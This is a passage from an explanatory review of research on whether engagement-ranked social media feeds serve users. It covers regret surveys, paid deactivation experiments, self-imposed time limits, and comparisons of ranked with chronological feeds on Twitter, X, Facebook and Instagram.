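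The share of recommended content still predicted regret in a model that controlled for the app, the length of the session and the person's reason for opening the app. This suggests that the association doesn't arise only because people see recommended content when they are bored and scrolling for a long time. The model cannot rule out other differences between sessions, such as mood.

Instagram sessions tended to begin with messages and posts from followed accounts, but after about a minute, recommended posts from strangers took up more of the time. On TikTok, recommended content dominated from the start. Some researchers have built tools for separating the two kinds of viewing. Ahmed and colleagues describe one, SwitchTube, which lets YouTube users switch between a mode that hides recommendations and one that shows them.

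The largest collection of regrets comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its browser extension let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, people in 91 countries reported 3,362 videos, and 71% of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. The most common categories were misinformation, violent or graphic content, hate speech, and spam or scams.

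The 71% means little by itself, because YouTube says that recommendations account for 70% of all views, according to DataEthics' *YouTube Regrets*. If both figures applied to the same viewers, people would be only about 5% more likely to report a recommended video than any other. Mozilla also found recommended videos 40% more likely to cause regret than ones people had searched for, according to the Daily Dot. The 5% and 40% figures could both be right, since people also reach videos through links and subscriptions, and the volunteers may not have watched YouTube as the average user does.

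The volunteers were unusual. Mozilla recruited them after years of campaigning for YouTube to be more open about its recommendations, and Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Findings* calls them "watch dogs". Of the 37,380 people who installed the extension, only 1,662 (about 4%) filed a report, according to Daily Dot's *Most videos people regretted watching on YouTube came from its recommendation algorithm*. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* explains that the organization chose not to define regret so that people could report whatever they found regrettable. Many seem to have reported videos they thought YouTube should not promote to anyone, which is different from regretting the time they spent watching. The reports are good evidence that YouTube recommended some objectionable videos, but they don't measure how often ordinary viewers regret what they watch.

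### Users who would prefer the platform not to exist

People sometimes use a platform in ways that don't make them better off, such as in sessions they later regret. Some may also use it only because everyone else does, and would be happier if nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

They recruited American college students in the summer of 2023, and the main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student considered three situations, all lasting four weeks:

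- The student deactivates their own account while everyone else carries on.
- The student deactivates their account after the researchers have asked all other participating students at the university to do the same for money.
- All participating students at the university, including this one, deactivate their accounts.

For the first two, the researchers varied the sum they offered until they found the least each student would accept. A computer would then draw a payment at random, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if their answers showed they would accept that much. Asking for more could not raise the payment but could make a student miss one they would have accepted, so students did best by answering honestly. For the third, students first chose between everyone deactivating and everyone staying. Those who wanted everyone to deactivate then said how much money they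 would give up for that.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment required when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

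The last row comes from a hypothetical question with no money at stake, and it reverses the order of the two platforms. The study is therefore better evidence that many users feel this way than of which platform is worse. The contrast with other apps is clearer. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without map apps.

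A user can be in such a trap without any lack of self-control. Suppose a student's wellbeing is 0 if nobody on campus has TikTok, −5 if everyone has it except her, and −2 if she has it too. We can then calculate two values:

value of using it, given that others do = −2 − (−5) = 3

value of its existence = −2 − 0 = −2

She joins because joining makes her 3 better off, and she would have to be paid to leave. But she is still 2 worse off than if TikTok did not exist. She isn't acting on impulse and would make the same choice after thinking it over.

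In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the value of doing something else is fixed, so a person with enough foresight can always avoid a loss by staying away. Here, staying away gets worse when other people use the platform. A time limit or a "not interested" button would not help this student, and her daily return to the app would look like satisfaction in the company's retention figures. Asked why they kept using a platform they wanted gone, 76% of the students on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mainly cited fear of missing out. Some gave addiction as their reason, so the two problems can occur together.

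The trap comes from other people's presence on the platform, so a chronological Instagram could create one too. The experiment therefore undermines the inference that people benefit from the platforms they use, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking causes the trap.

Students wanted an average of $39 to give up TikTok even after others had been asked to leave, yet would have paid $24 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. A simple fear of missing out doesn't explain this result. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few who still have access. In the $39 case, others were also free to refuse the request to leave. Students might also pay to remove TikTok because they think it is bad for other people. The comparison with map apps makes a general dislike of phones or technology companies an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out disapproval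 of TikTok in particular.

The sample is also limited, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a possible deactivation. Those who refused probably value the platforms more, though 39% of the Instagram users among them also preferred a world without Instagram. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. They acknowledge that this came close to deception. Participants in the Instagram survey thought, on average, that the deactivation had a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely were no keener to keep the platform.

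### Chronological or algorithmic

In a 2026 American poll, 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. But among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (30 August 2026) interprets this as a sign that regular users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to like it. That would fit Carroll and colleagues' simulations, in which a feed changes people's tastes and then satisfies the new ones. But people who already like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, and a poll taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

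Age complicates the comparison, since Sky TG24 notes a strong link between age and the preference for chronological order. In an earlier American poll by YouGov, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic displays by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. If the heaviest users are mostly young, their answers may reflect their age more than their hours online. Support for algorithmic displays among under-30s had risen from 38% in March 2023, but the polls don't show why.

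The wording of the question matters too. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans to rate each way of displaying posts separately. Chronological order was a good idea for a platform according to 76%, and 48% said the same of algorithmic order, so at least 24% approved of both. Many people who pick "chronological" when they have to choose may have no strong objection to a ranked feed, or may want to be able to switch.

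People who state a preference in a poll are also partly predicting what they would like. Someone who has used ranked feeds for years may picture a chronological feed as their current one without the annoying posts, but it might put a close friend's photograph below forty updates from a news outlet. Cunningham found that people return more often to engagement-ranked feeds, which suggests that a chronological feed would disappoint some of them, although the college students show that returning doesn't prove people are better off.

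### How far to trust people's answers

Faulty memory is the easiest of these problems to reduce. To say how social media has affected their lives, people have to summarize thousands of sessions, most of which they don't remember. Guo and colleagues avoided this by showing people their own screenshots on the same day. In studies that collect ratings of individual posts, and in platforms' own surveys, people also answer questions about something they have just seen.

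People may also give answers that sound respectable. Guo and colleagues' participants least regretted getting things done and talking to friends, which most people would approve of, and they knew that researchers would go through their sessions with them in interviews. But they regretted looking for entertainment about as much as looking for information. This counts against the explanation, because people trying to sound virtuous would probably have reported less regret about looking for information. Bursztyn and colleagues' design also offers some protection, because a student who only wanted to sound disapproving risked giving up real money.

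The hardest problem is that sincere regret can be wrong. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research showing that in the short term people tend to regret what they did, and in the long term what they failed to do. An evening survey will therefore record the hour someone spent scrolling, but probably not the friendship they let lapse by staying off the app. People can also fail to regret things that harmed them. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob comes to believe in conspiracy theories, and he would report no regret about the videos that persuaded him.

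Regret also depends on what people imagine they would otherwise have done. A student who scrolls for an hour before an exam compares that hour with an hour of revision. If the student would really have spent the hour watching television, the feed did much less harm than the regret suggests.

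## Experiments that remove or limit social media use

Researchers can observe what happens when people scroll less, instead of imagining it, by paying randomly chosen users to leave a platform or cut back. Because the offer is random, later differences between those users and the rest probably come from the offer and not from the kind of people who accept it.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They also knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. Their score on an index of wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the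 54th percentile.

People who had left Facebook for the four weeks used it less afterward and put a lower monetary value on it. The researchers conclude that the usual measures may overstate what a platform is worth to its users. The result also weakens the case for treating retention as a sign of welfare, since people apparently kept returning to Facebook partly out of habit. But the month away may have changed what they wanted, as well as showing them how little they missed it.

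*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, conducted before the 2020 presidential election. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds and deactivated participants' accounts. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Some participants were paid $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest were paid $25 to stay away for only the first of those weeks, so the study measures the effect of five additional weeks. Both groups knew they were in a deactivation study, which reduces the risk that one group reported feeling better just to please the researchers.

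| | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,637 | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Payment for leaving | $102 | $150 | $150 |
| Time away | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Comparison group | Stayed | Left for 1 week | Left for 1 week |
| Fall in daily use of the platform | 60 minutes | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Improvement | 0.09 SD | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |

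The 2020 figures combine three questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. On average, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result is also less certain. Its p-value was 0.016 before correcting for the 61 outcomes the study tested and 0.14 afterwards, above the researchers' threshold of 0.05.

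In Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025), the psychologist Christopher Ferguson objects that people don't notice effects smaller than about 0.41 SD, and that large samples make many meaningless relationships statistically significant. He adds that the survey questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. An individual would hardly notice a change of 0.06 SD, but most psychological interventions would also fall below Ferguson's threshold, since the average effects of nine types range from 0.16 to 0.42 SD. His point about large samples applies more to correlations than to randomized experiments, where a larger sample mainly reduces the role of chance.

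Small average effects can also hide larger ones in some groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so another study needs to confirm the results.

Participants may also differ from other users. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook experiment, and fewer than 20,000 ended up in the main sample. The researchers excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave Facebook, which probably removed many of the people who value it most and perhaps some who find it hardest to quit.

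Seven earlier randomized experiments, most with fewer than 1,000 people, found an average improvement of 0.11 SD. The apparent benefits can be much larger in studies without randomization. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 young adults chose to take a week off social media, and their depression symptoms fell by 24.8%, or 0.37 SD. But people who choose a detox may expect it to help, and people who feel bad when a study begins often feel better a week later anyway.

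### Separating habit from weak self-control

Deactivation experiments measure how people feel without a platform, but not whether they had been using it more than they meant to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure this directly in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They distinguish two reasons for heavy use. One is habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, where a person uses the app more than they would have chosen in advance. Only the second implies a gap between what people choose and what they want on reflection, since a person can be glad to have a habit.

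The experiment ran from March to July 2020 with 1,933 American adults who used Android phones. An app recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this averaged 153 minutes a day. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments independently, so some people received both and some neither.

In the first treatment, participants earned a bonus of $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks, up to $150. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This reduction alone is not evidence about self-control, because a person with perfect self-control would also cut back for money. After the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps less than the comparison group, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. This lasting reduction is evidence of habit. Participants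 no longer had a financial reason to hold back, so cutting back earlier had apparently weakened their desire to use the apps.

The second treatment let people set their own daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Most participants could extend the limit, but usually only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. A person who expects to stick to a plan gains nothing from an enforced limit, yet 89% of participants, without being paid to, set limits tight enough to cut into their usual use. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

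The limits reveal the gap because each person makes two decisions about using the app, one the day before and one with the app open. In the two-systems model, the person sets the limit using system 2 and reaches it while acting on system 1.

Self-control problems also have an indirect effect, because giving in today strengthens tomorrow's habit. The researchers used the bonus results to estimate it. In their model, one extra minute of daily use in a three-week period directly adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and ever smaller amounts later, for a total of about 0.49. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. If temptation disappeared permanently, the eventual reduction *D* would consist of those minutes plus the effect of a weaker habit:

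*D* = 24.3 + 0.49 × *D*

*D* = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of the original 153 minutes, the paper's main estimate of how much use comes from self-control problems.

The habit part of this estimate is less certain than the rest. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and his co-authors suggest that people's motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Without the habit part, the estimate would be 24.3 minutes, or 16% of use.

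Other considerations suggest the figure is higher. The calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but participants often extended them. If they had kept to their limits, they would have cut their use by about 53 minutes a day. The estimate was also larger under most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried, and when they reweighted the sample to resemble American adults.

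The method treats a plan made in advance as the person's considered preference, but a passing mood can affect such plans too. In the snack experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, hunger affected even plans for the following week. However, participants in *Digital Addiction* could revise their limits every day, and 78% still had binding limits more than three weeks after the final survey, so a passing mood is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

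The researchers did guide people through setting limits that matched the screen time they said was ideal, and they think just offering the tool would have had a smaller effect. Take-up elsewhere is far lower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports a former Meta data scientist's trial testimony about Instagram's optional break reminder, which Meta declined to turn on by default. A company that looked only at these take-up rates might conclude that almost nobody wants help stopping, when many people would accept help if someone walked them through the settings.

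Participants also vary widely around the 48-minute average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The monetary loss per user is small. The researchers estimate that temptation makes an hour on these apps seem $1.09 more valuable than it would have seemed in advance. The loss rises from almost nothing on the first excess minute to the full $1.09 an hour on the last, so it averages about half that rate. Over 24.3 excess minutes a day, it comes to $0.22, or $4.62 in three weeks. The brief puts the total for all American users at about $20 billion a year. It also cites estimates that individual platforms give their American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people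 can overuse a platform and still gain from having it. These figures leave out effects that build up over a longer period, such as greater peace of mind or the loss of contact with friends.

Measured wellbeing also changed little. The bonus raised it by 0.09 SD and the limits by 0.04 SD, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People reported better concentration and less distraction, but no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Judged by people's own plans, almost a third of their use may not serve their welfare, but cutting some of that use for a few weeks barely affects their mood.

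### Time limits that few people kept

Other researchers have set the limit themselves. In an influential 2018 study, Melissa Hunt and colleagues asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to spend no more than 10 minutes a day on each of Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram. Students in the limited group became less lonely, and those who started with high levels of depression became less depressed. The two groups did not differ on most other measures.

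Bradley, Howard and colleagues failed to replicate these findings in four studies for the journal *Clinical Psychological Science*, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. The first three studies included 644 iPhone users under 30, who sent in screenshots of their screen time. For three weeks, some used social media as usual, while others limited their use, generally to 30 minutes a day. The groups did not differ meaningfully in depression, anxiety, loneliness or life satisfaction.

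Hardly anyone kept to the 30-minute limit. Participants had been using social media for nearly three hours a day, so meeting it meant cutting their use by more than 80%. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes during even one week. In the fourth study, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. The limited group's use was not significantly lower than the comparison group's, and their wellbeing was no better.

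These results are good evidence that telling young adults to cut back does not make them feel better. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of actually cutting back, because the groups ended up using social media for similar amounts of time. Sample size is also a problem. If the fourth study had two equal groups and did not adjust for how people felt at the start, the standard error of its estimate would be about 0.13 SD, twice the improvement that the 2020 study found from leaving Facebook. The fourth study could easily have missed an improvement as small as the 2020 one, even if everyone had followed the instructions.

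The broken limits are also not proof of weak self-control. Someone who ignores a target that a researcher chose may prefer to keep scrolling, and Howard says there is little reason to expect results from people who are not especially motivated to change. In *Digital Addiction*, participants chose their own limits and software enforced them, and use fell by only 16% on average.

Some experiments with time limits have found benefits. Neuroscience News' *Limiting Social Media Use Boosts Mental Health* describes one with 230 college students, who had a 30-minute limit and automated reminders for two weeks. They became less anxious, depressed and lonely than other students, even if they sometimes went over the limit. The experiment had almost the same sample size as Bradley and colleagues' fourth study and a similar method, so the results do conflict. The difference may be due to how far students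 reduced their use, what they expected, or chance.

Motivation to cut back may explain part of the pattern. PsyPost's *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues* reports on a three-week trial with heavy users who had symptoms of depression or anxiety and were willing to consider cutting back. Their mental health improved and they slept more than the comparison group, although the researchers relied on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the limit. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness in distressed* (Dolan, 2026) reports that young adults with such symptoms also became less lonely under a one-hour limit. In *Digital Addiction*, both treatments improved survey outcomes two to three times as much among people who scored above the median for wanting to restrict their use or for signs of addiction. But people who want to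 cut back are also more likely to expect good results, which could influence their answers.

### Meta's internal deactivation study

Participants in these experiments inevitably know that they have left a platform, and many will have read that social media is bad for them. Meta has given this as a reason for abandoning one of its own studies.

*Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a project code-named Mercury. The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies. According to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then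 stopped further work and did not publish the findings, although one of its researchers insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to Fast Company, he said the problem was "expectation effects", meaning that participants' beliefs about social media had influenced their answers.

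Both sides therefore agree that Meta ran the study and ended it, and the quoted documents indicate the direction of the results. The press accounts do not give the number of participants, the size of the effects or how Meta decided who would leave Facebook. The documents behind the filing were not public at the time, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Project Mercury thus adds little to estimates of how much Facebook affects wellbeing, though its reported results are in the same direction as those of the published experiments.

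Stone's objection is reasonable, but it also applies to those experiments. The 2020 election study partly addressed it by having all participants deactivate for at least a week, and still found a small improvement. Outsiders would need the full study to judge whether expectations could explain Mercury's results. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst has since argued against releasing such work, telling a Tennessee jury that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it.

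### Leaving a platform and changing its ranking

When one person deactivates an account, everyone else stays on the platform. An experiment that paid the student in the TikTok trap to quit by herself would therefore measure a benefit from the app, but not what she would gain if the whole campus quit.

Australia is now trying removal on a larger scale. Since 10 December 2025, platforms there have risked fines if they fail to prevent under-16s from having accounts, and the Stanford Social Media Lab is helping the government evaluate the effects (Nowak, 2026, *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?*). But only one in four teenagers planned to stop using social media when the ban began, so many may still be on the platforms.

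None of these experiments isolates the effect of the ranking model. A person who leaves Instagram loses friends' photographs, comments, advertisements and notifications along with the recommended posts, and may switch to another ranked feed. In the 2020 study, people who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but reduced their total time on phone apps by only 9 minutes. The results therefore compare each platform with whatever people used instead, and most of them still had some feed. Testing the ranking itself requires an experiment that keeps people on the same service and changes only how it selects and orders posts.

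A social network can also do harm without ranking posts. Facebook reached some American colleges earlier than others in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this difference in timing to estimate Facebook's effect on students. They found, as Allcott and colleagues recount, that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, a larger effect than in the 2020 experiment.

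## Experiments that change how the feed is ranked

Researchers who test the ranking itself usually compare it with a chronological feed. The chronological feed also reflects users' choices, since people decide which accounts to follow, probably with some thought. If engagement is good evidence of what people want, users should like the ranked feed much better.

### Tweets that users rated themselves

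In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, and covered the screen so that participants couldn't read them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

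Each user then read all of the roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author seemed to express, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how they themselves now felt about that side. The table gives the average difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones.

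| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD | – |
| Hostility to the other side | – | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The pattern was the same when GPT-4, rather than readers, labeled the tweets.

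Someone may want to see a tweet that makes them angry, such as one about an injustice, so the last row is a better guide to whether the ranking served people. As a rough conversion, a user comparing one random tweet from each feed would prefer the ranked one about 52% of the time. If both tweets were political, they would prefer the ranked one only about 45% of the time. The overall average rose even though political tweets did worse, so the ranking presumably did better with other tweets.

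The ranked feed increased users' approval only slightly, although Twitter's internal tests had found that it increased the time people spent on the platform. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also judged tweets one by one in a survey, where reading a long argument takes more patience than scrolling past it.

### Ranking by what people say they want

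Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it was less angry and less partisan, and its tweets made readers happier.

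It also showed people more of what they already agreed with. The feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. By contrast, Twitter's engagement ranking had raised the share of political tweets expressing opposing views from 11% in the chronological feed to 16%.

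If a user asks for fewer opposing views and the feed shows fewer, they are no worse off by their own stated preference. The objection must be that citizens need to understand one another, or that people benefit from hearing good arguments against their beliefs. People are unlikely to think of either reason when deciding whether they want more tweets like the one in front of them.

Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile to the other side, the feed satisfied users' stated preferences just as well, with far fewer hostile tweets and no extra tilt towards the user's own side. A platform might do better still, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

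People can also say what they want in general terms, without rating individual posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave users sliders for 19 values, such as tradition or caring for others, and reordered their feeds to match. The new order was almost unrelated to the engagement ranking. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.06. This means that about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both rankings.

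In experiments with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that users could recognize feeds that matched their slider settings more often than they would by chance. They succeeded 72.6% of the time when the feed reflected one value and 61.5% when it reflected several. The sliders therefore work as controls, but these results don't show whether users would be glad a month later to have used the feed.

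### Why replies mislead the ranking

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers investigated why X's ranking departs from users' values. They surveyed 715 American users about the 19 values in September and October 2024, collected posts from both their feeds, and had an AI model rate the values each post expressed. The accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the ranking tended to promote posts that clashed with those values.

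The researchers also tracked what users did over 24 hours. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that users generally liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. People often reply to disagree, and the posts users replied to fitted their values less well. Democrats replied, on average, to posts that slightly conflicted with their values.

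Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). They can still be important because, under X's weights of August 2026, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. If all the other interactions were likes, replies would supply about 42% of the points. The ranking would then learn a great deal from the posts people argue with and show them more posts like these, which would lead to more arguments.

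Epstein and colleagues observed this pattern without changing anyone's feed, so they cannot be sure the loop caused it. Overall, the ranking favoured posts about tradition, rules and security, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature. *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers' article in Fast Company Middle East, reports that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. A ranking that promoted the same conservative-leaning posts to everybody would produce such a difference even if nobody replied in anger. Petrova adds that the most popular posts across X tended to fit Republican values better.

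Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support to the idea of a loop when responding to the study in August 2026. Bier said the company knew that angry replies were causing people to see more posts of that kind. X had just multiplied the weight of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. The change should have made much less difference if popularity alone had caused the problem.

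Ranking by people's declared values would avoid counting an argument with a post as approval of it. But in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein acknowledges that such ranking could produce feeds that mostly echo personal tastes, as the re-ranked tweets did in Milli and colleagues' study.

### Quick and slow choices as training data

Pausing over a post takes almost no effort compared with writing a reply. In the two-systems model, quick actions like pausing come mostly from system 1. Agan, Davenport and colleagues studied whether a model trained on hurried choices learns different things from one trained on slower choices (*Automating Automaticity*, 2023).

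In one laboratory experiment, researchers had people choose among film reviews and rushed some participants, selected at random. Participants tended to favour their own group, and the rushed ones did so more strongly. The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. According to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute, the recommender trained on rushed choices ranked reviews with more bias against other groups than the other recommender did, and was even more biased than the participants themselves.

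Sorting can turn a slight human tendency into a strict rule. Suppose people choose a reviewer from their own group 55% of the time when the reviews are equally good. A model that learns this tendency and ranks by predicted choice will put the reviewer from the person's own group first every time. The feed would then favor that group more strongly than people's choices did, and people scrolling from the top would add more such choices to the training data.

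Agan and colleagues also examined two Facebook systems. The News Feed learns from people's fairly automatic reactions to friends' posts. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom users choose more deliberately. The researchers found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users their Black friends' posts, and less likely to show Muslim users their Hindu friends' posts. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

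The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how quickly people choose, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiment, in which participants were randomly assigned to be rushed or not. But it does show that the laboratory result also appears outside an artificial task.

Collecting slower choices can correct biases that people reject on reflection, but it will preserve those they endorse. Ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group on Facebook, but on Twitter it increased the share of political tweets from people's own side. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. Someone who would be embarrassed to learn that they ignore friends of another religion may be content to ignore the other party.

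### Weeks and months on another feed

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people use a different feed over time, which ratings of individual posts cannot show. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, they moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election and compared them with users who kept the usual ranking.

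People on the chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. Guess and colleagues found that those on Facebook saw less uncivil content and fewer slurs. But on both platforms people saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's ranking had been showing them less of both. The researchers surveyed people between two weeks and three months after the change and found no significant effect on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

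*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment in which researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. This change also had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including belief in false claims.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment on X, run without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

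A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some of the participants would see under each setting:

| Average over the first 100 posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Switching the ranking on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD). Among people who had previously chosen the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who kept the chronological one. Switching the ranking off reduced engagement by 0.055 SD, which could be due to chance.

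Life satisfaction did not change significantly in either direction. For people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one, the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 SD, so an improvement of more than about 0.03 SD is unlikely. That is half the gain in emotional state from leaving Facebook in the 2020 deactivation study. The two studies measured different things on different platforms, and about 15% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants did not report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time. Still, if engagement ranking on X makes people noticeably less satisfied with life, seven weeks without it did not noticeably reverse the effect.

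Switching the ranking on changed people's opinions, moving them 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and current events, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched it off did not shift in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. However, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it themselves, and they may be easier to influence in this way than other users.

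This resembles Carroll and colleagues' simulations, in which a recommender changes what users want, though there is no evidence that X's ranking had learned to do this to increase engagement. It also complicates every comparison with a chronological feed, because the accounts people follow partly reflect what earlier rankings showed them. Comparing the two feeds on a single day will therefore miss some of the ranking's influence.

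### Hiding and demoting hostile posts

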